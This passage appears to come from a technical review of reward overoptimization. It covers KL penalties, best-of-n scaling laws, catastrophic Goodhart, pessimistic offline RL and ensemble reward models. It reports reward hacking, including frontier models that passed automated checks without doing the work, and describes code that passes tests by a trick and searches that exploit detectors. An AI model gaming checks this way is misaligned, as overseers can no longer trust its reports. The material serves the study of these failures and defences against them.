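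Another difference is that fine-tuning starts from a reference policy that imitates people, so its likely answers are mostly things a person might write. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that much of language models' decent behavior comes from this imitation. In contrast, CEM starts from broad random guesses, and MuZero's policy network learned its proposals from the agent's own earlier searches, so neither gives any particular weight to what a person would do.

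### MuZero's search also stays near a prior

The contrast is less sharp than this list suggests, because MuZero's tree search contains a penalty of its own. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, analyze the rule by which the search picks the next action to try. They show that the share of visits each action receives approximately solves

$$\max_{p}\;\sum_a q(a)\,p(a)-\lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,p),\qquad \lambda_N=\frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

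Here $p$ is a probability distribution over actions, $q(a)$ is the predicted return of action $a$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy network. $N$ is the number of simulations, $|A|$ the number of actions, and $c$ the constant from the selection rule. This objective has nearly the same form as the one in RLHF, although nobody designed the selection rule with it in mind.

Grill and colleagues tested this interpretation by replacing the visit shares with the exact solution of the problem. In Ms. Pacman, the two versions performed about equally well at 50 simulations per move, but the exact version did much better at 5. We would expect this if visit shares approximate the exact solution better with more simulations.

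The weight $\lambda_N$ that keeps the search close to the policy network shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of simulations. With $c=1.25$ and 18 actions, $\lambda_N$ is 0.13 after 50 simulations and 0.04 after 800. In RLHF, the corresponding weight $\beta$ does not shrink with more computation.

The direction of the divergence also differs, which matters a lot for unlikely actions. Suppose the policy network gives almost all its probability to one action and a tiny probability $p_0$ to another, which the value function overrates by $\Delta$. Solving the problem for these two actions shows that they become equally likely at $\Delta=2\lambda_N(1-2p_0)$, so the required advantage is never more than $2\lambda_N$, however small $p_0$ is. With $\lambda_N=0.13$ and values between 0 and 1, an advantage of 0.26 is enough. With RLHF's direction and the same coefficient, a one-in-a-billion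 action would need 2.7. The prior therefore does little to suppress an overrated action once MuZero's search has evaluated it.

MuZero is protected mostly because its search seldom evaluates unlikely actions. If an untried action has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and is initially rated 0.1 below the best action, the search first visits it after roughly 8,000 simulations, and MuZero's Atari searches use only 50. This fits the earlier finding that play in Breakout and Ms. Pacman got worse only when searches ran to thousands of simulations, though nobody has shown that visits to unlikely actions caused the decline.

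MuZero's prior also moves, because the policy network keeps learning from new searches. Applying the RLHF formula for $k$ rounds, with the same rewards and the latest policy as the new reference each time, gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{kr/\beta}$, so ten rounds at $\beta=1$ are equivalent to one round at $\beta=0.1$. A moving reference therefore slows the policy's change without limiting its total change. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient method for RLHF, also has a moving reference, in addition to any penalty toward the original model.

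A planner can have a fixed human prior if its designers have recordings of people. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, penalized search in chess and Go for departing from a policy that imitates human players. The penalized search predicted human moves better than imitation alone and played better. In a version of the board game Diplomacy without messages between players, their agent predicted human moves as well as the imitating policy and was substantially stronger.

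Dreamer 4 does something similar inside a learned world model. It freezes its imitation policy and penalizes the trained policy for diverging from it, with $\beta=0.3$ and the divergence measured in the same direction as in RLHF. Because the update ignores the size of each advantage, $\beta$ doesn't specify how much reward offsets a given divergence, and an absurdly high imagined return pushes the policy no harder than one slightly above expectation. That probably helps against rare, very large errors, a protection the standard RLHF objective lacks.

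| Method | Dynamics | Source of candidates | Pull toward a prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Exact | Samples from the current policy | Fixed penalty toward a model of human text |
| MuZero | Learned | Tree search guided by the policy network | Toward a network trained on earlier searches; fades with more simulations |
| CEM | Learned | Samples near the best earlier plans | None in the basic version |
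| Dreamer 4 | Learned | Samples from the current policy | Fixed penalty toward recorded players |

Dreamer 4 resembles RLHF more than it resembles CEM, except that its dynamics are learned. The sources of protection are therefore design choices that a builder can combine in other ways, and they don't depend on whether a system produces text or movements.

### True reward rises and then falls

Language models can also use plain search. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. This is decision-time planning with exact dynamics and a learned evaluator. The usual formula for how far it moves from the reference policy is

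$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. The formula assumes that the model almost never writes the same answer twice. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with the exact divergence in small examples, where the exact value levels off while the formula keeps growing. With ten equally likely answers, for instance, the divergence can't exceed $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats.

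Gao and colleagues measured what this search does to the true reward. Human ratings for so many answers would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human raters. They called its output the *gold* score. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on these labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized against the smaller models. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score followed

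$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d)$$

for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning with PPO. The $\alpha$ and $\beta$ here are fitted constants and have nothing to do with the penalty coefficient. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

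Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha_{\text{bon}}/(2\beta_{\text{bon}})$ and returns to zero, the reference policy's score, at four times the peak's KL divergence. The RL curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Larger reward models had smaller $\beta$ constants, so their curves declined more slowly. Using a larger policy did not noticeably worsen the problem, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

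Best-of-$n$ search can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely as it was before. Even with 60,000 samples, a one-in-a-billion answer appears at most 0.006 percent of the time. Since the gold score declined, the answers that lowered it must have been much more common than one in a billion. Calculations about extremely rare answers, like the one above with $20.7\beta$, therefore leave out the kind of overrated answer that lowered the score in this experiment.

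The optimizer's curse alone can't produce the decline either. Gao and colleagues derive the same fraction used earlier to calculate how much of an apparent gain is real, and point out that the gold score would always keep rising if the errors were independent and normally distributed. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, for which its scores track the gold score less well. The fast-arm example illustrated the same problem.

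The reinforcement learning experiments used no penalty for diverging from the original model, except in one set that varied the penalty. There, the penalty raised the predicted reward at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it helped about as much as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise says that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a chosen divergence. If that is right, the benefit comes from keeping the total divergence small, whether through a penalty or by stopping early.

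Similar declines occur without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the language model directly on the preference data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these declines. They used GPT-4's judgments of which answer was better in place of a gold score. A correction for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

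How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give an upper bound on the gain in true reward when the rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed:

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true rewards, $K$ the allowed divergence in nats, $M$ the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is close to that of the optimizer's curse. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2M)}$. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=0.01$, the second limit is 8.7 nats, and increasing $K$ beyond that can't raise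 the bound.

Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and compared up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for $\ln M$ and 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$. Under either logarithmic fit, more data helps slowly. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40 percent.

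In both sets of experiments, a reward model replaces human raters. Gao and colleagues note that real raters add a further error, because they sometimes prefer answers that only appear to be what they want. The experimenters can also use the gold model's scores to see where the peak is. A developer who sees only the predicted reward, which keeps rising, needs new human judgments to know when to stop.

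### When a KL penalty does not protect

A KL penalty penalizes changes in the policy's probabilities, so it works badly when a very small probability of extreme reward is enough to raise the average. A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for such rewards, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

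Suppose, for example, that under the reference policy the probability of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Rewards above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. A new policy that produces answers with rewards that high 1 percent of the time gets at least 10 points of average reward from them and diverges from the reference policy by only 0.15 nats. A policy that produces answers with rewards above a million once in 100,000 times also gets at least 10 points from them, and it diverges by only 0.0003 nats. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 points would require a divergence of 50 nats. The formula for $\pi^*$ also fails in the heavy-tailed case, because $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$.

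If the high rewards are errors, such a policy is no more useful than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They think training is more likely to increase both reward and divergence than to find exactly these policies.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, and so were one model's scores of 30,000 random token sequences. The other model's scores of random sequences were ambiguous. This is moderately good evidence that today's reward models have light tails. But 30,000 samples are too few to show how one-in-a-billion texts would score, and the token-swapping attack covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

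Light tails aren't sufficient either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Without independence, this can fail even if errors average zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, answers of middling quality have large errors and other answers have none. The highest scores then go to middling answers with large positive errors, and selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns average quality to its starting level. They suspect that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw a decline although reward models appear to have light tails.

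Another objection is that the reference policy is only a model of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computer program that could have produced the human behavior in its data and favors short ones. One such program acts as the person does until some new kind of event happens, then maximizes reward. Before the event, it fits the data just as well as the program that always imitates the person. If it is 30 bits longer, the imitator still gives programs of this type about a billionth of its total weight.

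A policy that maximizes reward after the event thus diverges from the imitator by at most about 21 nats in total over the rest of its operation. This bound holds however many actions the policy takes, because after the first few the imitator predicts more of the same. At $\beta=0.1$, the total penalty is about 2 points of reward. The penalty is this small even if the person would never have behaved this way, because it compares the policy with the imitator and not with the person. More training data helps extremely slowly, since simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

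No one can build this ideal imitator, and the theorem proves only that such a policy exists, not that a policy gradient would find it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the exact failure. They fine-tuned a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, and report that it exploited the base model's tendency to keep giving some probability to simple behavior, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic.

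### Larger updates in recent training

The reassuring view of RLHF depends on fine-tuning changing the model only a little. Aouad and colleagues still described a limit on divergence from the starting model as the consensus recipe in September 2026. But developers now also train language models at large scale on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programs that have to pass tests. Some published recipes for this training use a weak KL penalty or none at all.

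Replacing the reward model with a checker removes one source of error, since it is hard to give a correct final number too high a score. A pass-or-fail reward is also bounded, so the heavy-tail problem can't arise. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimum at $\beta=0.1$ can't raise the odds of one answer relative to another by more than a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. At $\beta=0.01$ the limit is $e^{100}$, about $2.7\times10^{43}$, which is too large to matter in practice.

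The checker can still be wrong, and any KL penalty weak enough to let the model learn a rare honest solution also lets it learn an equally rare trick. Suppose the starting model solves one hard programming task honestly once in 1,000 attempts. On a second task, it never succeeds honestly but passes the tests by a trick once in 1,000 attempts. The optimal policy's pass rate on either task is only 0.3 percent at $\beta=1$, but 96 percent at $\beta=0.1$.

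Sampling doesn't prevent reward exploitation at scale. With 64 attempts per task, a trick with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing per attempt appears at least once in about 6 percent of tasks, or about 600 of 10,000 tasks. Developers and outside evaluators have documented frontier models that passed automated checks without doing the work the checks were meant to verify.

Even without a KL penalty, training starts from a model of human text and can reinforce only what that model, or a later version of it, writes. The first ways it finds to exploit the reward are therefore likely to resemble things people do, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the task. How long this resemblance lasts in a long training run is an empirical question. KL divergence alone can't answer it, because a small, targeted change can alter behavior a great deal, while a large one may affect only wording.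 Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

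## How much do pessimism and uncertainty estimates help?

A KL penalty keeps a policy close to a reference policy, whether or not the learned models are reliable near it. *Pessimism* targets model errors more directly by lowering a plan's estimated score, with a larger reduction when the estimate is more uncertain. The agent may then choose a plan with a lower but more certain score over one with a higher but doubtful score. The correction for the optimizer's curse worked this way, but the designer had to know how large the errors tended to be. A real agent has to estimate their size, usually with more learned networks.

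The most common uncertainty estimate comes from an *ensemble*, a set of networks trained on the same prediction task from different initial weights. Training brings their predictions closer together where data is plentiful, but the initial weights have more influence where data is scarce, so disagreement between the networks is a sign of uncertainty.

### Three ways to penalize uncertainty

An agent can subtract the uncertainty from the reward at every imagined step. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, do this for *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and gets no chance to correct its mistakes by acting. The penalized reward is

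$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A standard algorithm then trains a policy on imagined rollouts with these rewards. Each network in their ensemble predicts a bell curve over the next state and reward, and $u$ is the largest spread that any of the networks predicts. So the original MOPO doesn't measure disagreement, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes MOPO-style penalties in those terms. A network can predict a narrow spread and still be wrong where it has no data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the penalty to world models for real robots, and there $u$ estimates only the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data.

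An agent can also end the rollout where the model is uncertain. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) trains four networks and computes the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to a permanent HALT state with a large negative reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead ends the rollout with a reward of 0 from then on. This is pessimistic only if the agent would otherwise have earned more than 0. In a task where every step has a reward of -1, a planner might seek out uncertain states to end the rollout early.

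Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets a plan take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, while MOReL ends the rollout at the first step that exceeds its uncertainty threshold.

A planner that compares whole plans can use a lower bound on the score instead. Each member of the ensemble predicts the plan's score, and the planner ranks plans by the mean minus $k$ standard deviations. Suppose a sound plan has a mean score of 8 and a disagreement of 0.5, and a plan that exploits the models has a mean score of 12 and a disagreement of 3:

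| Plan | Mean score | Disagreement | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Exploiting plan | 12 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Exploiting plan, if all members share the mistake | 12 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 11 |

The sound plan scores higher than the exploiting plan only when $k$ is above 1.6, and the designer has no way of knowing this threshold in advance. If all ensemble members share the mistake, both plans receive the same penalty, so the exploiting plan keeps its 4-point lead at every $k$.

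### What the penalty guarantees

MOPO has a proof behind it. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true return of a policy, $\hat J(\pi)$ its predicted return, and $\epsilon(\pi)$ the total uncertainty $u$ along its imagined rollouts, discounted in the same way as rewards. Yu and colleagues assume that $u$ is at least as large as the world model's true error for every state and action. If $\lambda$ is large enough, then every policy satisfies

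$$\hat J(\pi)-\lambda\,\epsilon(\pi)\;\le\; J(\pi)$$

At each step of the rollout, the world model may predict the wrong next state. The resulting error in the return is at most the probability of a wrong state times the largest difference in value between two states. Over the whole rollout, these errors add up to at most $\lambda\,\epsilon(\pi)$.

No policy can then have a penalized score above its true return, so a search that maximizes the penalized score can't gain from a model error without also gaining in reality. For the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalized score, and any other policy $\pi$, it follows that

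$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon(\pi)$$

The factor of 2 arises because the world model may underrate $\pi$ by as much as $\lambda\,\epsilon(\pi)$, and the penalty subtracts another $\lambda\,\epsilon(\pi)$. If $\pi$ is the policy that collected the data, $\epsilon(\pi)$ should be small, so the new policy should be at least about as good as $\pi$.

All of this depends on $u$ bounding the true error, including for actions that nobody has recorded. If $u$ is too small for one kind of plan, a search may find plans of that kind. Yu and colleagues say that their estimate has no such guarantee, and they treat $\lambda$ as a setting to tune. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) says that rules of thumb replace the bound in practice.

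A valid bound might also be too loose to be useful. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the world model puts 1 percent of its probability on wrong next states. In the proof, $\lambda$ is then 99, so with $u=0.01$ the penalty is 0.99 per step. A policy with the maximum predicted return of 100 scores only 1 after the penalty, although the sharper bound of Lobel and Parr shows that its true return is at least 50. The NeurIPS meta-review of *MOPO* (2020) also mentions that the bound is loose.

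MOReL's guarantee is similar. The designer has to guarantee that the model's error is at most $\alpha$ in the region that the agent treats as known. A policy's return in the pessimistic model then exceeds its true return by at most a term proportional to $\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$, plus a term for errors about the starting state. Measuring disagreement among four networks does not guarantee that the model's error stays within $\alpha$.

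*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that both proofs also assume the agent knows the reward function. Yu and colleagues suggest treating the reward as part of the predicted state, so $u$ must also cover reward errors. This is hard to do for a reward learned from human judgments. When the gripper stops in front of the cup, the world model predicts the frame correctly, so an uncertainty estimate for the dynamics gives no reason to penalize the plan.

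### Results with learned dynamics

The penalties help in practice even though their assumptions fail. Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 data sets from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded behavior from simulated running and hopping robots. A random policy scores 0 on this benchmark and an expert scores 100. MOPO averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for MBPO, a similar algorithm without the penalty, and scored higher on 11 of the 12 data sets. Some of these differences are uncertain because scores varied a lot between training runs.

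Kidambi and colleagues compared learning curves with and without pessimism. Without it, the policy at first did about as well as earlier offline methods, but on three of the four robots its real performance dropped after a few hundred updates. They take this as a sign that training had overexploited the model. With MOReL, their pessimistic method, performance improved steadily, and the return in the pessimistic model never rose much above the real return. MOReL averaged 64.4 points on the D4RL data sets.

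Benchmark gains of this kind don't show exactly how much exploitation the penalty prevented. In *Edge-of-Reach*, several such methods failed when run with the true dynamics, which implies that they depend on more than protection from model errors.

### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers applied the same idea to language models after Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward rises and then falls. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues train several reward models and combine their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score (*worst-case optimization*), or the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

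Suppose four of five reward models give a bad answer a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 20, while all five give a good answer 3. Averaging the scores ranks the bad answer higher, at 4.8 to 3. Taking the lowest score, as worst-case optimization does, ranks the good answer higher, at 3 to 1. The variance penalty with $\lambda=0.1$ also ranks the good answer higher, because it lowers the bad answer's score to about −1. Worst-case optimization works as long as at least one reward model doesn't overrate the answer. This has to be true of every answer the policy might learn to write, which is hard to achieve with only a few reward models.

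*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) builds on this work and that of Eisenstein and colleagues with a design that needs less compute. It replaces three separate reward models with a single network that has three output layers. The experiment used reward models and a policy with 1.3 billion parameters, and a gold reward model with 6.7 billion. With one reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The network with three output layers did better than that, and about as well as three complete networks. This is a little surprising, because output layers on a shared network should make more of the same mistakes. Perhaps three complete networks trained on the same comparisons aren't much more independent. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) keeps only the worst-case and variance forms, as the more effective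 ones.

In these experiments, the gold model's labels are correct by definition, but human ratings can contain errors that every member of the ensemble learns. In the earlier example, raters on average scored the gripper in front of the cup above a real attempt, and every reward model that learns from enough of their ratings will do the same. Because the members agree, taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement doesn't change which plan is chosen.

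### Can a detector recognize failing plans?

Another approach is to compute a warning score for each plan and reject suspicious ones. Tian and colleagues tested several scores on plans for problems that CEM had solved at an earlier iteration. They measured each score by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

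| Warning score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the range of the training data | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The scores based on predictions perform close to chance. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the search, which has already selected plans whose predicted future looks like success. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real frame is.

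Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, report a much more encouraging result. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters, built like Dreamer 4, on recordings from 200 simulated tasks. They argue that its errors are mainly a problem of data coverage and occur mostly in situations that are rare in the recordings. Three scores, which need no extra training, predict these errors:

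- how much a predicted latent state changes when the model decodes it into a picture and encodes that picture again
- how much the prediction still shifts during the last steps of generating it
- how much predictions differ when generation starts from different random noise

Hansen and Wang divide each of the three scores by the typical amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes raise them all. On held-out recordings, the scores detected when the model ignores the agent's actions with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89, and rollouts no better than repeating the last frame with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94. But the amount of motion alone reached 0.93 at detecting these rollouts, so much of that accuracy doesn't require a sophisticated detector.

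Both papers tested a version of the distance to the nearest training example. It reached 0.73 to 0.81 on Hansen and Wang's recordings but only 0.46 to 0.47 on the plans that CEM had optimized, probably because the recorded behavior hadn't been selected to look good under the world model. The models and tasks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Hansen and Wang also aggregate their results by task, so their figures partly reflect how well the distance separates hard tasks from easy ones, while a planner has to compare plans for the same problem.

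They did not measure how accurate their scores were on plans optimized against the model. They used the scores as a reward for collecting new data in poorly covered situations, not as a penalty. Their results therefore show that ordinary prediction errors are detectable, but detectors could still fail on plans that a search has selected.

### Reading the actions back from the predicted states

A penalty only has to make failing plans rank below working plans for the same problem, even if it can't identify failing plans across many problems. Suppose the best failing plan has a predicted cost 0.2 lower than the best working plan. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the working plan ranks higher if its penalty before weighting is more than 0.4 smaller, even if both penalties are far from the true errors.

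Tian and colleagues built such a penalty, the *round-trip check*, on the fact that every plan comes with its own actions. If the world model's prediction is right, the predicted states should match those actions. The check works as follows:

1. Before planning, train a small network on the world model's recordings. It sees two consecutive encoded frames, five actions apart, and predicts the sum of those five actions.
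2. During planning, predict the states for each candidate plan, and use the small network to estimate which action sums would have produced them.
3. Compare the estimated sums with the planned ones, and call the average squared difference $r$.
4. Add $r$ to the predicted cost $\hat c$:

$$\tilde c=\hat c+\beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current iteration, which puts both terms on the same scale. The weight $\beta$ is the only setting, and Tian and colleagues chose it from four values using about 50 separate problems per task.

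As an invented example, a plan's five actions might add up to 10 units to the right, while the predicted states are only as far apart as in recordings where the actions added up to 6. The check penalizes the plan for the 4-unit difference. It uses sums because the same five actions can lead to the same place in different orders, so the two states don't reveal the individual actions. In TwoRoom, a network predicted the sum almost perfectly but predicted the individual actions no better than their average.

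On Wall, the check raised CEM's success rate from 0.39 to 0.76. For comparison, Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among five world models, the released one and four they retrained, and reached 0.61. A world model fine-tuned on corrected position data reached 0.82 without any check.

It is unclear why the ensemble helped, since the position labels in the training data were wrong and all its members could have learned the same mistake. The members may have disagreed about actions larger than any in the recordings. Simply limiting actions to the recorded range raised success on Wall to 0.52 but lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom.

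Tian and colleagues also tested the check with the other combinations of task, planner and world model:

| Task | Planner | World model | Success alone | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Cube | CEM | LeWorldModel | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWorldModel | 0.62 | 0.72 |
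| Reacher | CEM | LeWorldModel | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWorldModel | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| PushT | CEM | LeWorldModel | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWorldModel | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The check did not significantly help any of the six planners that seldom lost a problem they had solved, and five of them did slightly or considerably worse with it. Tian and colleagues recommend against using it on such planners. On Reacher, the gain was small even though the planner lost many problems it had solved. Reacher's actions are forces on the joints, and their effects don't simply add up. With replanning, the check still helped on Cube, from 0.70 to 0.81, but made almost no difference on Wall (0.88 and 0.89), where the standard test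 stops each search early and then replans.

The check compares a plan only with the world model's prediction, so it can't detect when a reward model overrates an outcome that the world model predicted correctly.

### Is the uncertainty estimate another target for the search?

A planner that minimizes cost plus penalty will favor plans whose penalty is too small, for the same reason that it favors plans whose cost is underestimated. Adding an uncertainty estimate could therefore just move the problem from the cost to the penalty. Tian and colleagues mention that attackers have bypassed detectors of adversarial images by designing attacks against those detectors.

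Tian and colleagues' longer searches give some support to this worry. When CEM ran for 60 iterations instead of 30, success on Wall with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Success without the check fell by the same amount, so the check helped a lot at both settings but didn't stop the longer search from lowering success. It's unclear whether the longer search exploited the check or the remaining error in the world model. Success barely changed on Cube and TwoRoom. They used only planners that sample plans, and a planner that follows gradients through the small network might find its weaknesses faster.

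One reply is that the planner now has to exploit two errors at once, and plans that allow this should be rarer. How much rarer depends on how independent the errors are. Suppose each of three reward models overrates one plan in 1,000, and the planner uses the lowest of the three scores. If the errors are independent, all three overrate the same plan only once in a billion. But if the three models share a tenth of their errors, they all overrate one plan in 10,000. The planner can then compare about ten times as many plans as with a single model before it runs the same risk, which is useful, but a stronger search soon exceeds that number.

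The other reply is MOPO's proof that if the penalty bounds the error for every state and action, no amount of search can make a policy look better than it is. The objection therefore applies to estimates that fail to bound the error somewhere the planner can reach, and none of the learned estimates discussed here has been proved to avoid this.

### Does pessimism rule out useful new plans?

Suppose the planner with $k=2$ also considers a new plan whose predicted value of 11 is correct, but on which the ensemble disagrees by 3. The plan's penalized score is 5, so the planner rejects it in favor of the sound plan with 7. The new plan looks much like the exploiting one if we have only the ensemble's predictions, so a penalty strong enough to reject all exploits will also reject some of the best plans.

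There is evidence of this drawback. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the data include expert behavior. In one of Yu and colleagues' own tests, half of the data for the Hopper robot came from a fully trained policy. MOPO scored only 24 points, while plain imitation scored 112 and MBPO, which has no penalty, scored 56. Chen and colleagues likewise found with HaWMPO that too strong a penalty discards useful imagined experience.

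However, MOReL scored 109 points on the same Hopper data, so pessimism itself wasn't the problem there. How the penalty is designed and tuned probably matters a great deal.

A penalty on model error need not discourage new behavior, because the world model may generalize well to that behavior, and then a good estimate of its error stays small. Yu and colleagues tested this with recordings of a simulated Half-cheetah running, from which the agent had to learn to jump. The best recorded episode was worth 1,809 points under the new reward, while MOPO reached 4,017 and MBPO 2,971. In a similar task, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle after recordings of it running straight ahead. MOPO reached 2,531 points, the best recorded episode 2,312, and MBPO only 14. In these tasks the penalty helped the agent go beyond its data, presumably because it kept the policy away from new behaviors that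 the model predicted badly.

Some of the loss also comes from missing data rather than pessimism. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in some environments, every algorithm that learns only from the recordings must fall short of the best policy, because that policy visits situations the recordings lack. In their experiments, MOReL's return on Half-cheetah was 6,028 with data from a partly trained policy and 2,698 with data from random actions.

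None of this shows how strong the penalty should be for a new task. Tian and colleagues were able to choose $\beta$ by running plans in a simulator that reported whether each one had worked. When only people can judge the outcomes, someone has to rate every trial, and errors that the raters share will also affect the choice of penalty.

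## How much does limiting the search help?

An uncertainty penalty only works if the agent can estimate where its models are wrong. A designer who doesn't trust that estimate can limit the search instead, so the planner has fewer chances to reach an overrated plan. The planner can look fewer steps ahead, compare fewer plans, stay close to recorded behavior, or choose at random among highly rated plans instead of taking the top one. Each of these limits also rules out some plans that would have worked.

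### Planning with a shorter horizon

A task's discount factor sets how much later rewards count. A planner can use a lower one, which makes it more short-sighted. This can only hurt if the model is perfect, but *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza et al., 2015) showed that it can help when the agent estimates its model from limited data.

Write $h_{\text{eval}}$ for the task's effective horizon and $h$ for the shorter one that the planner uses. Suppose the agent has seen $n$ outcomes of every action in every state and knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. It computes the best policy for its estimated model. With probability at least $1-p$, the true value of this policy falls short of the best possible value by at most

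$$R_{\max}\,(h_{\text{eval}}-h)\;+\;2R_{\max}\,h^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_h|}{p}}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The term on the left is the price of ignoring later rewards, and it shrinks as the planner looks further ahead. The term on the right comes from errors in the model, and it grows with the horizon but shrinks with more data. The best horizon is therefore usually somewhere in between, and it gets longer as data accumulates.

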